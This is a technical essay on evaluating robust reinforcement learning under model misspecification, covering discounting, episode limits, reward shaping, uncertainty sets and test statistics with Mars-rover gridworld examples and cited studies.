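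Suppose now that every move carries a penalty of 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, and that the episode ends after 200 steps. Without discounting, a rover that never takes a risk and uses all 200 steps loses 2, twice the penalty for a crash. At γ = 0.9 the later steps hardly count, and the total penalty over the same 200 steps is only about 0.1.

| Setting | Going, p = 0.005 | Going, p = 0.2 | Waiting | Going pays |
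|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, waiting free | 0.83 | −0.96 | 0 | while p is below 0.038 |
| No discount, step cost 0.01, limit 200 | 0.65 | −1.01 | −2 | at every p |
| γ = 0.9, waiting free | 0.11 | −0.71 | 0 | while p is below 0.016 |
| γ = 0.9, step cost 0.01, limit 200 | 0.03 | −0.74 | −0.10 | while p is below 0.019 |

At p = 0.2 the rover fails on 98% of its trips. In the second row it should still set out, because crashing early ends the step penalties with the smallest total loss. A robust agent that plans for p = 0.2 and an ordinary agent that plans for p = 0.005 would therefore both set out. An experimenter who compared them would find no difference and might conclude that robust planning has no effect. At γ = 0.9, with the same grid, failure rule and rewards, the robust agent stays put and the ordinary one sets out.

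Plotting the results can cause the same reversal. If both agents train with γ = 0.9 but the experimenter plots the undiscounted sum of rewards per test episode, the agent that stays put scores −2 at every p. The agent that sets out never averages below about −1.03, so it looks better even where it nearly always crashes. With discounted returns, the agent that stays put is ahead from p = 0.019 upwards. A graph of "reward" against failure probability therefore needs a note on whether the rewards are discounted, and a count of crashes beside it.

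The reported total also depends on when the experimenter records it. Some learning curves for the 2023 rover have sudden spikes, which Derman and colleagues attribute to logging in the middle of an episode. At that point the rover had received step penalties but not the reward for reaching the goal.

Designers can prevent the perverse result by penalizing a crash more than the longest possible wait. Without discounting, the crash penalty has to exceed the per-step penalty times the episode limit, a product of 2 in the rover example. With discounting and no episode limit, it has to exceed the per-step penalty divided by 1 − γ, and the 2015 grid's crash penalty is twice that threshold. If the undiscounted rover's crash penalty is raised from 1 to 3, going is the better choice only while p is below about 0.07, and the robust and ordinary agents again behave differently.

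Meeting the condition removes the incentive to crash but does not make the agent safe. The same penalty can also make the agent more cautious at some points on a route than at others. In the 2015 grid, a vehicle at the start would accept a detour of two extra moves at the end of its trip to avoid a 0.8% risk of an immediate crash. If the risk lies halfway along the direct route, it has to be at least 2.2% to justify the same detour, because the extra moves are closer in time and therefore reduce the return more.

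### Discounting and the effective horizon

A discount factor γ affects an agent's choices in the same way as a constant chance, 1 − γ, that the episode will end after each step, with no penalty or further reward. At γ = 0.9, that chance is 10% per step. The failure probability in the 2019 rover's training was 0.5% per move, so discounting reduced the value of a distant goal far more than the danger did. At the start, a goal worth 1 that is 18 moves away counts for 0.9^17, or 0.17, while a failure on the first move counts in full. This is why the threshold in the third row of the table is 0.016 rather than 0.038.

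The gap widens quickly with distance. On a 20 by 20 grid with γ = 0.9, no penalty for waiting and rewards of 1 and −1, going has a higher expected return than waiting only while p is below about 0.002. A rover with a correct model and a failure probability of 0.005 should therefore stay in its corner, although it would arrive 83% of the time if it went. Enlarging the grid to make the test harder, without changing anything else, would produce a task in which all competent agents stay where they start.

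Researchers summarise this effect with the effective horizon, usually defined as 1/(1 − γ). This equals the sum of the discount weights and, under the interpretation above, the average number of steps before the episode stops. About a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so it is a rough scale rather than a sharp cutoff.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps later |
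|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 |

Chow and colleagues state "an effective horizon of 200 steps" for γ = 0.95, but the usual formula, 1/(1 − γ), gives 20. A horizon of 200 would require γ = 0.995. Their results suggest that they used 0.95. They report average costs of 18.1 and 18.9 on the successful runs of two policies, and the shortest route costs about 18.3 at γ = 0.95 but would cost about 43 at 0.995. The 200 may refer to the point after which events have almost no effect on the expected cost, since a crash 200 steps from now adds only 0.0014 to it at γ = 0.95. The choice of γ matters to anyone who copies the penalty formula, 2/(1 − γ), which gives 40 at 0.95 but 400 at 0.995.

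Discounting also makes a detour look shorter than it is. The two average costs in that experiment differ by only 0.7, or 4%, but on a route of this length that corresponds to about ten extra moves, roughly a fifth of the direct distance. A reader who took the costs as a measure of fuel would think the longer routes used almost no extra fuel.

The 2019 rover has an episode limit of 200 steps, but its discount gives an effective horizon of 10 steps. From the start of an episode, a reward at the 200th step has a weight of less than a billionth, so the rover has no practical reason to plan around the limit. The limit still affects how much experience each training episode provides and whether a slow trip counts as a success in testing.

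### Timeouts as acceptable failures

An agent that has not reached the goal when the episode limit arrives has failed at its task, but it may not have done any harm. Kenton and colleagues call a timeout an acceptable failure and contact with lava an unacceptable one. They report the share of maps solved and the share of catastrophes separately, and the remaining episodes ended in neither. One of their agents has a trained classifier that can veto actions it predicts to be catastrophic, and the episode ends if it vetoes every action. The separate figures show a trade-off that a single average reward could have hidden. The agent with the classifier had fewer catastrophes than the plain agent, but it also solved fewer maps when trained on more than 100 of them.

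The reason for counting timeouts as acceptable is that a stranded rover, unlike a wrecked one, can wait for new instructions. This assumes that the agent always has somewhere safe to wait, which is true of the 2019 rover but not of every grid. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit, and a drone that hovers until its battery is empty will fall.

Kenton and colleagues' evaluation treats a timeout as acceptable. The rewards in the lava grid are consistent with this, since a timeout earns 0, midway between the rewards for the goal and the lava. The rewards in their second environment, a simplified version of the video game CoinRun, are not, because the agent earns 5 for reaching a coin and −5 for either hitting an obstacle or running out of time after 1,000 steps. An agent that maximises undiscounted reward therefore has no reason to prefer a timeout to a fall into lava, and should attempt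 any jump that might succeed. With discounting, a timeout penalty many steps away counts for almost nothing, so waiting becomes attractive.

Kenton and colleagues found that combining several trained agents reduced catastrophes in the lava grid but made no significant difference in CoinRun. They suspect the reason is the delay between a mistake and its result, because an agent in mid-jump can no longer avoid the lava. That is plausible, but the two environments also reward timeouts differently, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

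An episode limit can also turn a harmless disturbance into a failure. Suppose a slip only leaves the rover where it is, and the rover needs 18 successful moves within 200 steps. At a slip probability of 0.5, it almost always arrives in time. At 0.9, it needs 180 attempts on average and arrives in time in just over 70% of episodes, and at 0.95 in about 1%. When an experimenter raises the slip probability in testing and keeps the limit fixed, part of the drop in success may come from the limit rather than from any danger. This affects careful agents most, because they take longer routes. A tight limit would, for example, record the slow but safe route across the slippery version of Cliff Walking as a failure.

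### Ending an episode and cutting it off

A crash and a timeout both stop the stream of data, but they mean different things for an agent that learns values. Most of these agents learn from one transition at a time. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

r + γV(s′) if the task continues from s′, and r alone if it has ended

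When an episode ends in a crash, the correct learning target is the reward r alone, because the rover can receive no further rewards or penalties. When an episode ends only because it reached the time limit, the target also needs γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, because the rover would have continued from s′. Leaving this term out incorrectly counts all later rewards and penalties as zero.

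When every step carries a penalty, treating the time limit as an ending makes the future look better than it is, because the learner values it at zero. For example, the waiting rover with a penalty of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.9 has a true value of −0.1 if it can wait indefinitely. The correct target on the last step before the limit is −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.1), or −0.1. If the learner treats the limit as an ending, the target is −0.01, a tenth of the correct size. With a limit of 200 steps, this affects only one step in 200 and changes the learned value by about 4%. With a limit of ten steps, the learned value would be roughly half the true value.

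The algorithm that Tessler and colleagues used for their 2018 rover handles a related case correctly. It collects experience in short stretches and works backwards through each one to compute the returns. If a stretch ends in a terminal state, the calculation starts from 0. If the stretch ends only because it is full, the calculation starts from the learner's current estimate of the last state's value. With five-step stretches, starting from 0 every time would make the total penalty for endless wandering appear to be 0.05 instead of 1, and a goal 20 moves away would have no influence.

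Whether a step limit ends the task or only interrupts it depends on what the designer intends. If the mission is over after 200 steps, nothing after the 200th step should count. Derman and colleagues treat the limit this way in the theory behind the 2019 rover. They give each step of the episode its own value function and set all values after the last step to 0. They do the same for the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty, which also accumulates over future steps. Lally and colleagues likewise let the policy depend on the time step as well as the state, and count nothing beyond the end of the path.

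If the deadline is real, the best action can depend on how much time remains. In the undiscounted example with a reward of −0.01 per step and p = 0.2, a rover in the starting corner with 200 steps left should set out, because waiting gives a return of −2 and going gives −1.01. With 100 steps left it should stay, because the return from waiting rises to −1. An agent that sees its position but not the clock cannot follow both rules. It learns a single value for waiting in that corner, which depends on the learning method. Updating one transition at a time leads to −2, while averaging the returns from every visit leads to about −1. The designer can solve this by adding the number of remaining steps to the state, which multiplies the number of states by 200. A grid of 100 cells would then have 20,000 states, which is still a small problem.

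Without discounting, this rover's episode limit cannot be treated as an interruption, because the total penalty for waiting would grow without bound and the learned value would never converge. Kenton and colleagues, who use no discount, avoid this problem because their limit ends the task, with a stated reward of 0. Gymnasium reports an end to the task as termination and an interruption as truncation, and leaves it to the learning algorithm to treat them differently. Published results depend on whether the algorithm does, so anyone describing a benchmark should state whether its limit is a termination or a truncation.

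### Shaped rewards

On a large grid, an agent that explores at random may never reach the goal and so have nothing to learn from. Designers often respond by shaping the reward, which means adding smaller rewards along the way. An obvious choice is a bonus for each move towards the goal, but in the 2019 type of grid this rewards exactly the moves that can fail.

In the earlier case with rewards of 1 and −1, no penalty for waiting and no discount, adding a bonus of 0.05 for every successful move towards the goal gives a rover that arrives an extra 0.9. This raises the failure probability p up to which the trip is worth making from 0.038 to about 0.072. At p = 0.05, the rover will set out even though it fails on 60% of trips and should stay put. Below about p = 0.048, the bonus alone makes a move towards the goal worthwhile and moves away carry no penalty, so the rover can go back and forth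 collecting bonuses until the time is nearly up.

A more careful scheme avoids both effects. The designer assigns every state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. When the discounted additions are summed over an episode, all but the first and last terms cancel. If every state in which an episode can end has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ of the starting state. Neither the agent's actions nor the transition probabilities can change that amount, so the additions leave the ranking of policies unchanged under every model in the uncertainty set, including the nominal one.

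The condition on final states is easy to get wrong. Let Φ be −0.05 times the distance to the goal, so that it is −0.9 at the start and, without discounting, each move towards the goal earns 0.05. A rover that fails ten moves from the goal has collected 0.4, so the failure must add another 0.5 for the terms to cancel. A designer may well leave that term out because rewarding a crash looks absurd, but without it the shaped rewards penalise early failures more than late ones. The same applies at the episode limit. If a rover that stays in its corner until time runs out does not receive its 0.9, while all others do, the shaping has in effect added a penalty of 0.9 for waiting.

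Tessler and colleagues use "reward shaping" in another sense, to mean adding a fixed-weight penalty to the reward instead of setting a cap. They tested four weights on six simulated robots, aiming to keep average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. With a weight of 0.1, a four-legged robot's torque averaged 16.6% and its reward fell by about a quarter. The same weight also met the target on a simulated cheetah, but the reward fell from about 2,990 to below zero. On a swimming robot, torque stayed above the target at 32.8%, and the reward fell by more than 80%. The right weight depends on how much reward the task offers, which the designer may not know before training. Tessler and colleagues add that the reward grows as the agent improves, so a weight suited to the end of training can be so heavy at the start that the agent learns only to avoid the penalty.

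Reward shaping can also directly interfere with a test of robustness. Training in the 2023 grid involves no slips, but if the designer added a small penalty for every cell next to a rock, an ordinary agent would learn to keep away from rocks and would perform much better when slips appeared in testing. This protection would come from the designer's knowledge of where slips are dangerous, not from the planning method. If both kinds of agent receive the penalty, the gap between them narrows. If only the robust agent receives it, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of planning for a wrong model.

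## How a wrong model is simulated and what is measured

An experiment on model misspecification normally follows six steps:

1. Choose a nominal model, such as a rover grid in which each move towards the goal fails with probability 0.005.
2. Choose an uncertainty set for the robust methods. The other methods see only the nominal model.
3. Train all the agents.
4. Freeze their policies, so that they cannot learn anything from the test.
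5. Run each policy under a range of true models, for example with failure probabilities from 0 to 0.3.
6. Plot each agent's return against the parameter that changed.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) trains agents on Cartpole under nominal conditions only, then tests them under changed conditions, such as a longer or shorter pole.

In a typical plot, the ordinary agent's performance starts higher than the robust agent's but falls faster as the model error grows. The gap at the nominal value measures the robust agent's conservatism, and the point where the curves cross shows how large the error must be before the robust agent does better. Shazman and colleagues found such a crossing on Cartpole. Their planner's model assumed very little random disturbance of the pole, but the true disturbance was much larger in a narrow strip of the track.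 The ordinary planner did better when this hidden disturbance was at the low end of the tested range, and the robust one did better at the high end.

A curve can fall because the agent's plan was wrong, because the task became harder, or both. On the 2019 rover grid, no agent can get from corner to corner more than 1.8% of the time at a failure probability of 0.2. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can add a curve for the best policy at each tested value, which takes little compute on a small grid. Shazman and colleagues avoided the problem on Frozen Lake by keeping the true ice the same and changing the planner's model of it, so any drop in return came from the model.

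### Ways to make the model wrong

The simplest method is to change the failure or slip probability. As with the 2023 rover, the agent's choices stop mattering once the disturbance is strong enough, so the range needs an upper limit. *MAVRL* (2026), which is about learning reward functions from several types of feedback, raises the probability of a random action on three grids from 0 to 0.8. The grids have five actions, and a "random" action is always one the agent did not choose. At 0.8, each action has a probability of 0.2 whatever the agent does, and all the methods score the same. With four actions, the same happens at 0.75. Past that point, the chosen action is the least likely one, so a good policy would usually do worse than random moves.

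Moving the obstacles, as Chow and colleagues did in 2015, makes the model almost completely wrong about moves into a rock's old or new position but leaves it exactly right everywhere else, so no single number describes the size of the error well. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes similar tests in MiniGrid, a library of small grid tasks. Large walls block parts of the maze, or small obstacles appear all over it. Another test moves the goal, which changes the reward but not the transitions.

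The MiniGrid comparison also controls for how much nominal performance each method gives up. The agents earn a bonus for varied behaviour during training, and the experimenters gave each type of bonus the largest weight that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%. Without such a rule, one method can look more robust than another only because its designer set it to be more cautious.

A third option is to change the dynamics while the agent is still learning. In a 2019 Cartpole experiment, Derman and colleagues waited until a robust agent and an uncertainty-aware one had both converged, then changed the pole length from 0.75 to 1.25. The uncertainty-aware agent recovered, while the robust agent never got back to its earlier best. Since neither policy was frozen, the experiment measured how well the agents relearn, which may not predict how well a fixed policy tolerates a change.

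An experimenter can give a Bayesian agent a wrong prior, the probability distribution over possible models that the agent starts with. In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) drew many test problems at random from a known distribution. The agent's prior was that distribution in the accurate case and a much vaguer one in the inaccurate case.

One of their domains is a 5 by 5 grid in which a failed move leaves the agent where it is. Reaching the far corner earns 10 and sends the agent back to the start. Each move in each cell has its own success probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the agent has to find a reliable path. Another is a chain of five states in which a move either advances the agent or sends it back to the beginning.

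| Method | Grid, accurate prior | Grid, inaccurate prior | Chain, accurate prior | Chain, inaccurate prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPS-DS (searches for a strategy before the test) | 7.03 | 1.09 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| ε-greedy (plans with its average model, sometimes acts at random) | 6.90 | 0.63 | 40.6 | 37.7 |
| BEB (adds a bonus for rarely seen transitions) | 6.76 | 0.29 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| SBOSS (plans with models sampled from its beliefs) | 4.50 | 0.29 | 35.9 | 38.8 |
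| Random actions | 0.22 | 0.23 | 31.1 | 31.7 |

On the grid, the wrong prior removed most of every method's advantage over random actions, but on the chain most methods lost only a few points. This is probably because the vague prior treats every transition as if the agent had already seen it once, including impossible ones such as a jump across the grid. An agent on the grid has to try a move 21 times in the same cell before its estimate assigns half of the probability to the two possible outcomes, while an agent on the chain needs only one try.

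The grid has 96 combinations of cell and move, so learning them all to that standard would take about 2,000 tries. The benchmark ends each run once the remaining discounted reward is negligible, which at γ = 0.95, for example, would be after about 190 steps. The inaccurate case therefore mainly tests how quickly an agent learns. It doesn't test safety, because the worst result of a failed move is a delay.

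The scores also favour methods with many adjustable settings, because Castronovo and colleagues report each method's best score over all the settings they tried. They tried 40 settings for OPPS-DS and 10 for BEB.

An experimenter can also let the error arise naturally by estimating the model from a small sample. On their grid of nearly equal actions, Zhang and colleagues drew a fixed number of samples for each state and action, estimated the success probabilities and planned with the estimates. If one action succeeds with probability 0.52 and another with 0.48, the worse action looks better nearly 30% of the time with 100 samples of each, and about 4% of the time with 1,000.

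Rare failures cause more trouble because the samples may not include any. If a move fails with probability 0.005, there is a 61% chance that 100 samples will include no failure, and a planner that uses the raw frequencies will then treat the move as perfectly safe. These errors vary between cells and between data sets, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure many times.

Shazman and colleagues made their Frozen Lake model wrong only beside the holes, on the grounds that real data sets often have the least data where the danger is greatest. Their robust planner assumed the worst case in those cells and used the ordinary calculation elsewhere, which avoided needless caution there.

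### How the uncertainty set is built

Experimenters commonly build an uncertainty set in one of three ways. They can list several values of a parameter, such as the 15 failure probabilities in the 2019 rover's set. They can also include every model within a certain distance of the nominal one, or use the models that remain plausible given the data.

When an experimenter lists failure probabilities for the 2019 grid, only the largest matters, since the worst model is always the one that fails most. With rewards of 1 and −1, no discounting and no penalty for waiting, the break-even failure probability from the far corner is 0.038. An exact robust planner therefore leaves the corner if the largest probability in the list is 0.03 and stays there if it is 0.05. The choice of list decides the main result before training begins, and training can only add approximation error.

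Distance-based sets are less transparent. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, use three measures of distance between the nominal distribution Q and another distribution P:

- Total variation: half the sum of |P − Q| over the outcomes
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the sum of P ln(P/Q)
- χ² divergence: the sum of (P − Q)²/Q

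Suppose a move either succeeds or fails. For each measure, the table below uses the radius that lets a nominal failure probability of 0.1 rise to at most 0.2, and applies the same radius to lower nominal probabilities.

| Measure (radius) | Worst p if nominal is 0.1 | Worst p if nominal is 0.005 | Worst p if nominal is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (0.1) | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| KL (0.044) | 0.2 | 0.038 | 0 |
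| χ² (0.111) | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0 |

The three sets agree at 0.1 and differ widely at the rover's training value of 0.005. At that value, the rover would stay in its corner under the total variation set and leave it under the χ² set, while the KL set is almost exactly at the threshold. Saying that two methods used "the same level of uncertainty" therefore means little unless they also used the same measure.

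The last column matters even more for safety, because a KL or χ² set of any radius excludes events that have zero probability under the nominal model. The 2023 rover trained without slips, so such a set around its nominal model would contain no slips and would not protect against them. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) still defines its uncertainty set as a KL ball around the training environment.

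A total variation set can include new events, but it often includes too many. On Frozen Lake at the largest error tested, the slip probability was 0.6, and an agent walking past a single hole had a true risk of 0.3 of falling in. The set also contained a model in which every slip led into the hole, so the robust planner planned for a risk of 0.6, twice the true risk.

He and colleagues also study a softer version, in which nature may choose any model but the agent gets a credit that grows with the model's distance from the nominal one. The experimenter no longer sets a radius but still has to choose how fast the credit grows.

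Sets based on data can adapt as observations arrive. Derman and colleagues start with a prior, update it after each observation, and include every distribution whose summed absolute difference from the current average is at most ψ. The centre of the set moves with the data, but the set does not shrink, because they keep ψ fixed. Recomputing the best radius each time would take too much computation. They used this set in the version of their algorithm for small problems. The neural network version, which they ran on the rover grid and Cartpole, kept a fixed list of models.

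A radius that does reflect the evidence adds to the pessimism that rectangularity already causes, because the individual sets have to be wide. To be 95% sure that a set is right about all 400 state-action pairs on a 10 by 10 grid, the standard method allows each pair an error probability of only 0.05/400, or one in 8,000.

### Can a set cover failures nobody has seen?

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) object to robust planning because it usually assumes that the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. To learn them everywhere, an agent has to explore everywhere, including the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

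*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) makes this objection precise. In training, the agent starts in a good state and always stays there. The worst model in the uncertainty set moves it to a bad state with probability ρ, and the agent can't learn from training how to act there. For any learning algorithm, there is a problem of this type on which the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of training episodes, so more training does not bring the average shortfall per episode toward zero.

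An agent may not need to visit a failure state if it already knows how bad failure is. Several proofs assume a "fail state" that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. If all other rewards are zero or positive, no state can be worse, and the agent has nothing to learn about how to act in the fail state. As He and colleagues explain, the direction of the worst change is then known in advance. This assumption fits a grid where a crash ends the episode, as long as the rewards make crashing the worst outcome.

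Where there is no such state, He et al. show that the difficulty depends on how much more often the worst-case dynamics lead to a state than the training dynamics do. If training reaches a state once in 10,000 episodes and the worst-case model reaches it once in ten, the ratio is 1,000. They prove that an agent can learn efficiently when the largest such ratio is moderate, and that the problem can become exponentially hard when the ratio has no limit. So the objection applies fully only when training almost never reaches states that the worst-case dynamics reach often.

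I think the reply succeeds against the claim that an agent must have experienced every failure, but it leaves a practical problem.

An uncertainty set of the same size around every move gives the agent no information about where failure is likely. Suppose that moves never fail in the nominal model, that rewards are never negative, and that a total variation set of radius ρ surrounds every move. In the worst case, each move then leads to the fail state with probability ρ, and the planner replaces γV(s′) with γ(1 − ρ)V(s′), which is the same as using a lower discount factor. The agent will prefer shorter routes, but it has no reason to keep away from rocks. To give it one, the designer has to widen the set near the rocks, as Shazman and colleagues did near the holes, which requires knowing where the danger is.

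Cohen and Hutter's own proposal does not need that knowledge. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over a very large class of possible worlds. It selects the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case return among them. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a specified class for the first time, even if the designers never listed that event. The proof assumes that the true world is in the agent's class of models. The mentor may still cause the event, and the exact agent would take too much computation to run.

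### What to measure

The corridor example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Continuing from cell A is worth 9 − 18p, and stopping is worth 2. The table compares the two policies at p = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with equal weight on each value of p.

| Measure | Go on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 3.6 | 2 |
| Worst return over the range | 0 | 2 |
| Mean failure rate | 30% | 0% |
| Values of p that break a 20% cap on failures | 2 of 3 | none |
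| Largest regret | 2 | 5.2 |

Regret is the difference between the best possible return under the true model and the return the agent gets. Going on has the better mean return and the smaller maximum regret, while stopping is better on the other three measures. The mean and the worst return also depend on the tested range. If the experimenter added p = 0.7 and p = 0.9, the mean return from going on would fall to 0, and stopping would be better on that measure too.

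"Regret" has a second meaning in work on robust learning. He et al. define it as the gap between the best achievable worst-case return and the worst-case return of the agent's policy, summed over the training episodes. If the uncertainty set for p runs from 0.1 to 0.5, stopping has zero regret in this sense even when the true p is 0.1, although its ordinary regret is then 5.2.

A map of the cells an agent visited can show how it avoided failure, which none of these numbers does. Derman and colleagues drew such maps for the 2019 rover from 100 test episodes, colouring each cell by its share of visits. An agent that takes a careful detour and one that never leaves its corner may both have a failure rate of zero, but their maps look very different.

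### How many test episodes are enough

An agent that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent episodes is (1 − f)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Derman and colleagues used 200 episodes in their Cartpole tests. If a policy completes that many without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1.5%, or three failures in every 200 episodes. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

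Comparing two agents is harder still. If one fails in 10% of episodes and the other in 5%, a standard test with 200 episodes per agent will detect the difference slightly less than half the time. Castronovo and colleagues reduced the noise by running both agents on the same set of random problems and testing the average difference between their scores, which largely cancels out differences in problem difficulty.

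*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) turns these calculations into a pass-or-fail certificate for a finished policy. It is meant for buyers who can run a policy but cannot inspect it. An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a cost budget. The tester runs 10,000 episodes in each setting and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the number of failures observed. The policy passes if the bound is at most 5%.

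The certificates have 90% confidence for a whole family of settings, not for each one separately. With nine combinations of sensor and action noise, each bound may be wrong with a probability of only 0.1/9, or about 1.1%. GS and colleagues tested simulated robots trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a cap on cost. These are some of the results without added noise:

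| Robot and training | Missed goal | Over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO with cap | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| Point, TRPO with cap | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |
| Car, TRPO with cap | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |
| Car, PPO without cap | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | fail |

The car trained with PPO always reached its goal, so it would have passed a test of task success alone. The car trained with TRPO and a cap failed although its observed rate was below 5%, because 10,000 episodes were too few to rule out a true rate slightly above the limit.

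The effect of noise depended heavily on where it was added. Random noise in the point robot's actions, scaled to 10% of their range, left its failure rate at about 3%, while sensor noise at half that scale raised the rate to 39%. Only the action noise changes the transition probabilities, because sensor noise affects only what the agent observes. GS and colleagues also changed the car's mass and friction, delayed its actions and rearranged its surroundings.

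The verdicts depend heavily on the cost budget. The capped agents trained with a limit of 25, but the certificates allow 100 per episode. For the capped ant under small adversarial disturbances, the upper bound averages 3% at a budget of 100 and 80% at a budget of 25. This is partly because the training limit applies to the average cost, and an agent that averages exactly 25 will usually exceed 25 in many episodes.

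The certificates for reward are much weaker than those for failure. The point robot's average reward was 21.7, but its guaranteed minimum was −278. GS and colleagues bound rewards with Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of possible returns. With 10,000 episodes, the gap of about 300 between the average and the guaranteed minimum implies an assumed range of about 20,000.

GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with few episodes and adding more only if a pass still looks possible. By their figures, a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence requires 45 episodes with no failures or 77 with one. But the guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of episodes beforehand. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% has a 10% chance of passing at 45 episodes. If the tester continues to 77 after seeing one failure in the first 45, the policy's total chance of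 passing rises to about 14.5%. A tester who wants to check the results repeatedly needs a stricter criterion at each check.

On a small grid, most of this sampling is unnecessary. Once the experimenter has frozen the policy and chosen the true model, the failure probability from each cell is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next cells, with 1 for a crash and 0 for the goal. A 10 by 10 grid gives about 100 linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly and without sampling error. Results still vary between training runs, since the same algorithm can produce a safe policy from one random seed and an unsafe one from another. GS and colleagues trained one policy per robot and algorithm, from a single seed, so each certificate applies to that policy and not to the algorithm that produced it.

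## Robust and uncertainty-aware agents compared on the Mars rover grid

Derman and colleagues built the 2019 rover grid to test a way of making robust agents less conservative. Their method, presented at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, adds an estimate of the agent's own uncertainty to a robust agent's worst-case values. They compared it with three simpler agents on the seven-state problem, the rover grid and Cartpole. They reported that the new agent was less conservative than the robust one and less sensitive to model error than the others. Readers can check part of this result by hand because the rover's failure rule is simple.

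### Four agents

All four agents are versions of deep Q-learning. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for every action. Training moves each estimate towards a target, as in the earlier learning rule for state values, but with the best next Q-value in place of V(s′):

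ordinary target = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. On the rover grid, an ordinary DQN fails on about one in every 200 moves towards the goal, so its values reflect a failure probability of 0.005.

Robust DQN uses a different target, which Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2017) introduced in *Deep Robust Kalman Filter*. It replaces the observed next state with the worst average over the uncertainty set U:

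robust target = r + γ min over P in U of Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

If U is a short list of models, the algorithm computes the average once for each model and keeps the lowest. This requires the probability of each outcome under every model on the list, which ordinary DQN does not need.

The third agent, DQN-UBE, keeps the ordinary values but chooses its actions differently. UBE stands for the uncertainty Bellman equation, from O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*. An agent with limited data considers many transition models plausible, and each of them implies a different Q-value. The variance of the Q-value across these models measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty. Computing it exactly is too expensive in most problems, so O'Donoghue and colleagues proved an upper bound, u, that a program can compute step by step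 in the same way as a value. The agent then draws a random number ζ for each action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + β ζ √u(s, a)

where β is a constant that the experimenter chooses. An action with a low estimated value still gets tried now and then if its value is uncertain.

The recursion adds variances because adding standard deviations would overestimate the total uncertainty. Suppose an action leads through a chain of ten states with independent uncertain rewards, each with a variance of 0.1. The total reward has a variance of 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. An agent that adds up a separate bonus for each state's standard deviation would get 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2, and would choose the chain too often. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this case with a chain worth 0 on average and an alternative worth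 1. Their agent quickly settled on the alternative, while an agent with separate bonuses took much longer. Their rule also improved on the usual random exploration in 51 of 57 Atari games.

DQN-URBE combines the robust target with the random disturbance. Its network has two outputs, one for the robust values and one for the uncertainty, and training one does not affect the other directly.

| Agent | Source of the values | Choice of action |
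|---|---|---|
| DQN | Observed transitions | Highest value |
| Robust DQN | Worst model in a list | Highest value |
| DQN-UBE | Observed transitions | Highest value after a random disturbance |
| DQN-URBE | Worst model in a list | Highest value after a random disturbance |

### The uncertainty robust Bellman equation

URBE stands for the uncertainty robust Bellman equation. It bounds the variance of a robust Q-value, which is the return under the worst model in a set that the agent builds from its data:

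w(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ π(a′ | s′) E[p̂(s′ | s, a)] w(s′, a′), summing over s′ and a′

Here p̂ is the worst transition distribution in the set, and E is the average over the agent's current beliefs. The first term, ν, is the local uncertainty about this action's effect, and the sum adds the uncertainty from later steps. The factor is γ² because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The calculation starts with w = 0 after the last step of the episode and works backwards. Derman and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution for any fixed policy and that w is never smaller than the true variance.

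The proof's two stated assumptions are that rewards have a known limit and that, under the worst-case model, the agent never returns to a state within an episode. A rover that can move in four directions breaks the second assumption, but adding the time step to the state restores it, as O'Donoghue and colleagues point out for the original equation. The proof also needs rectangularity.

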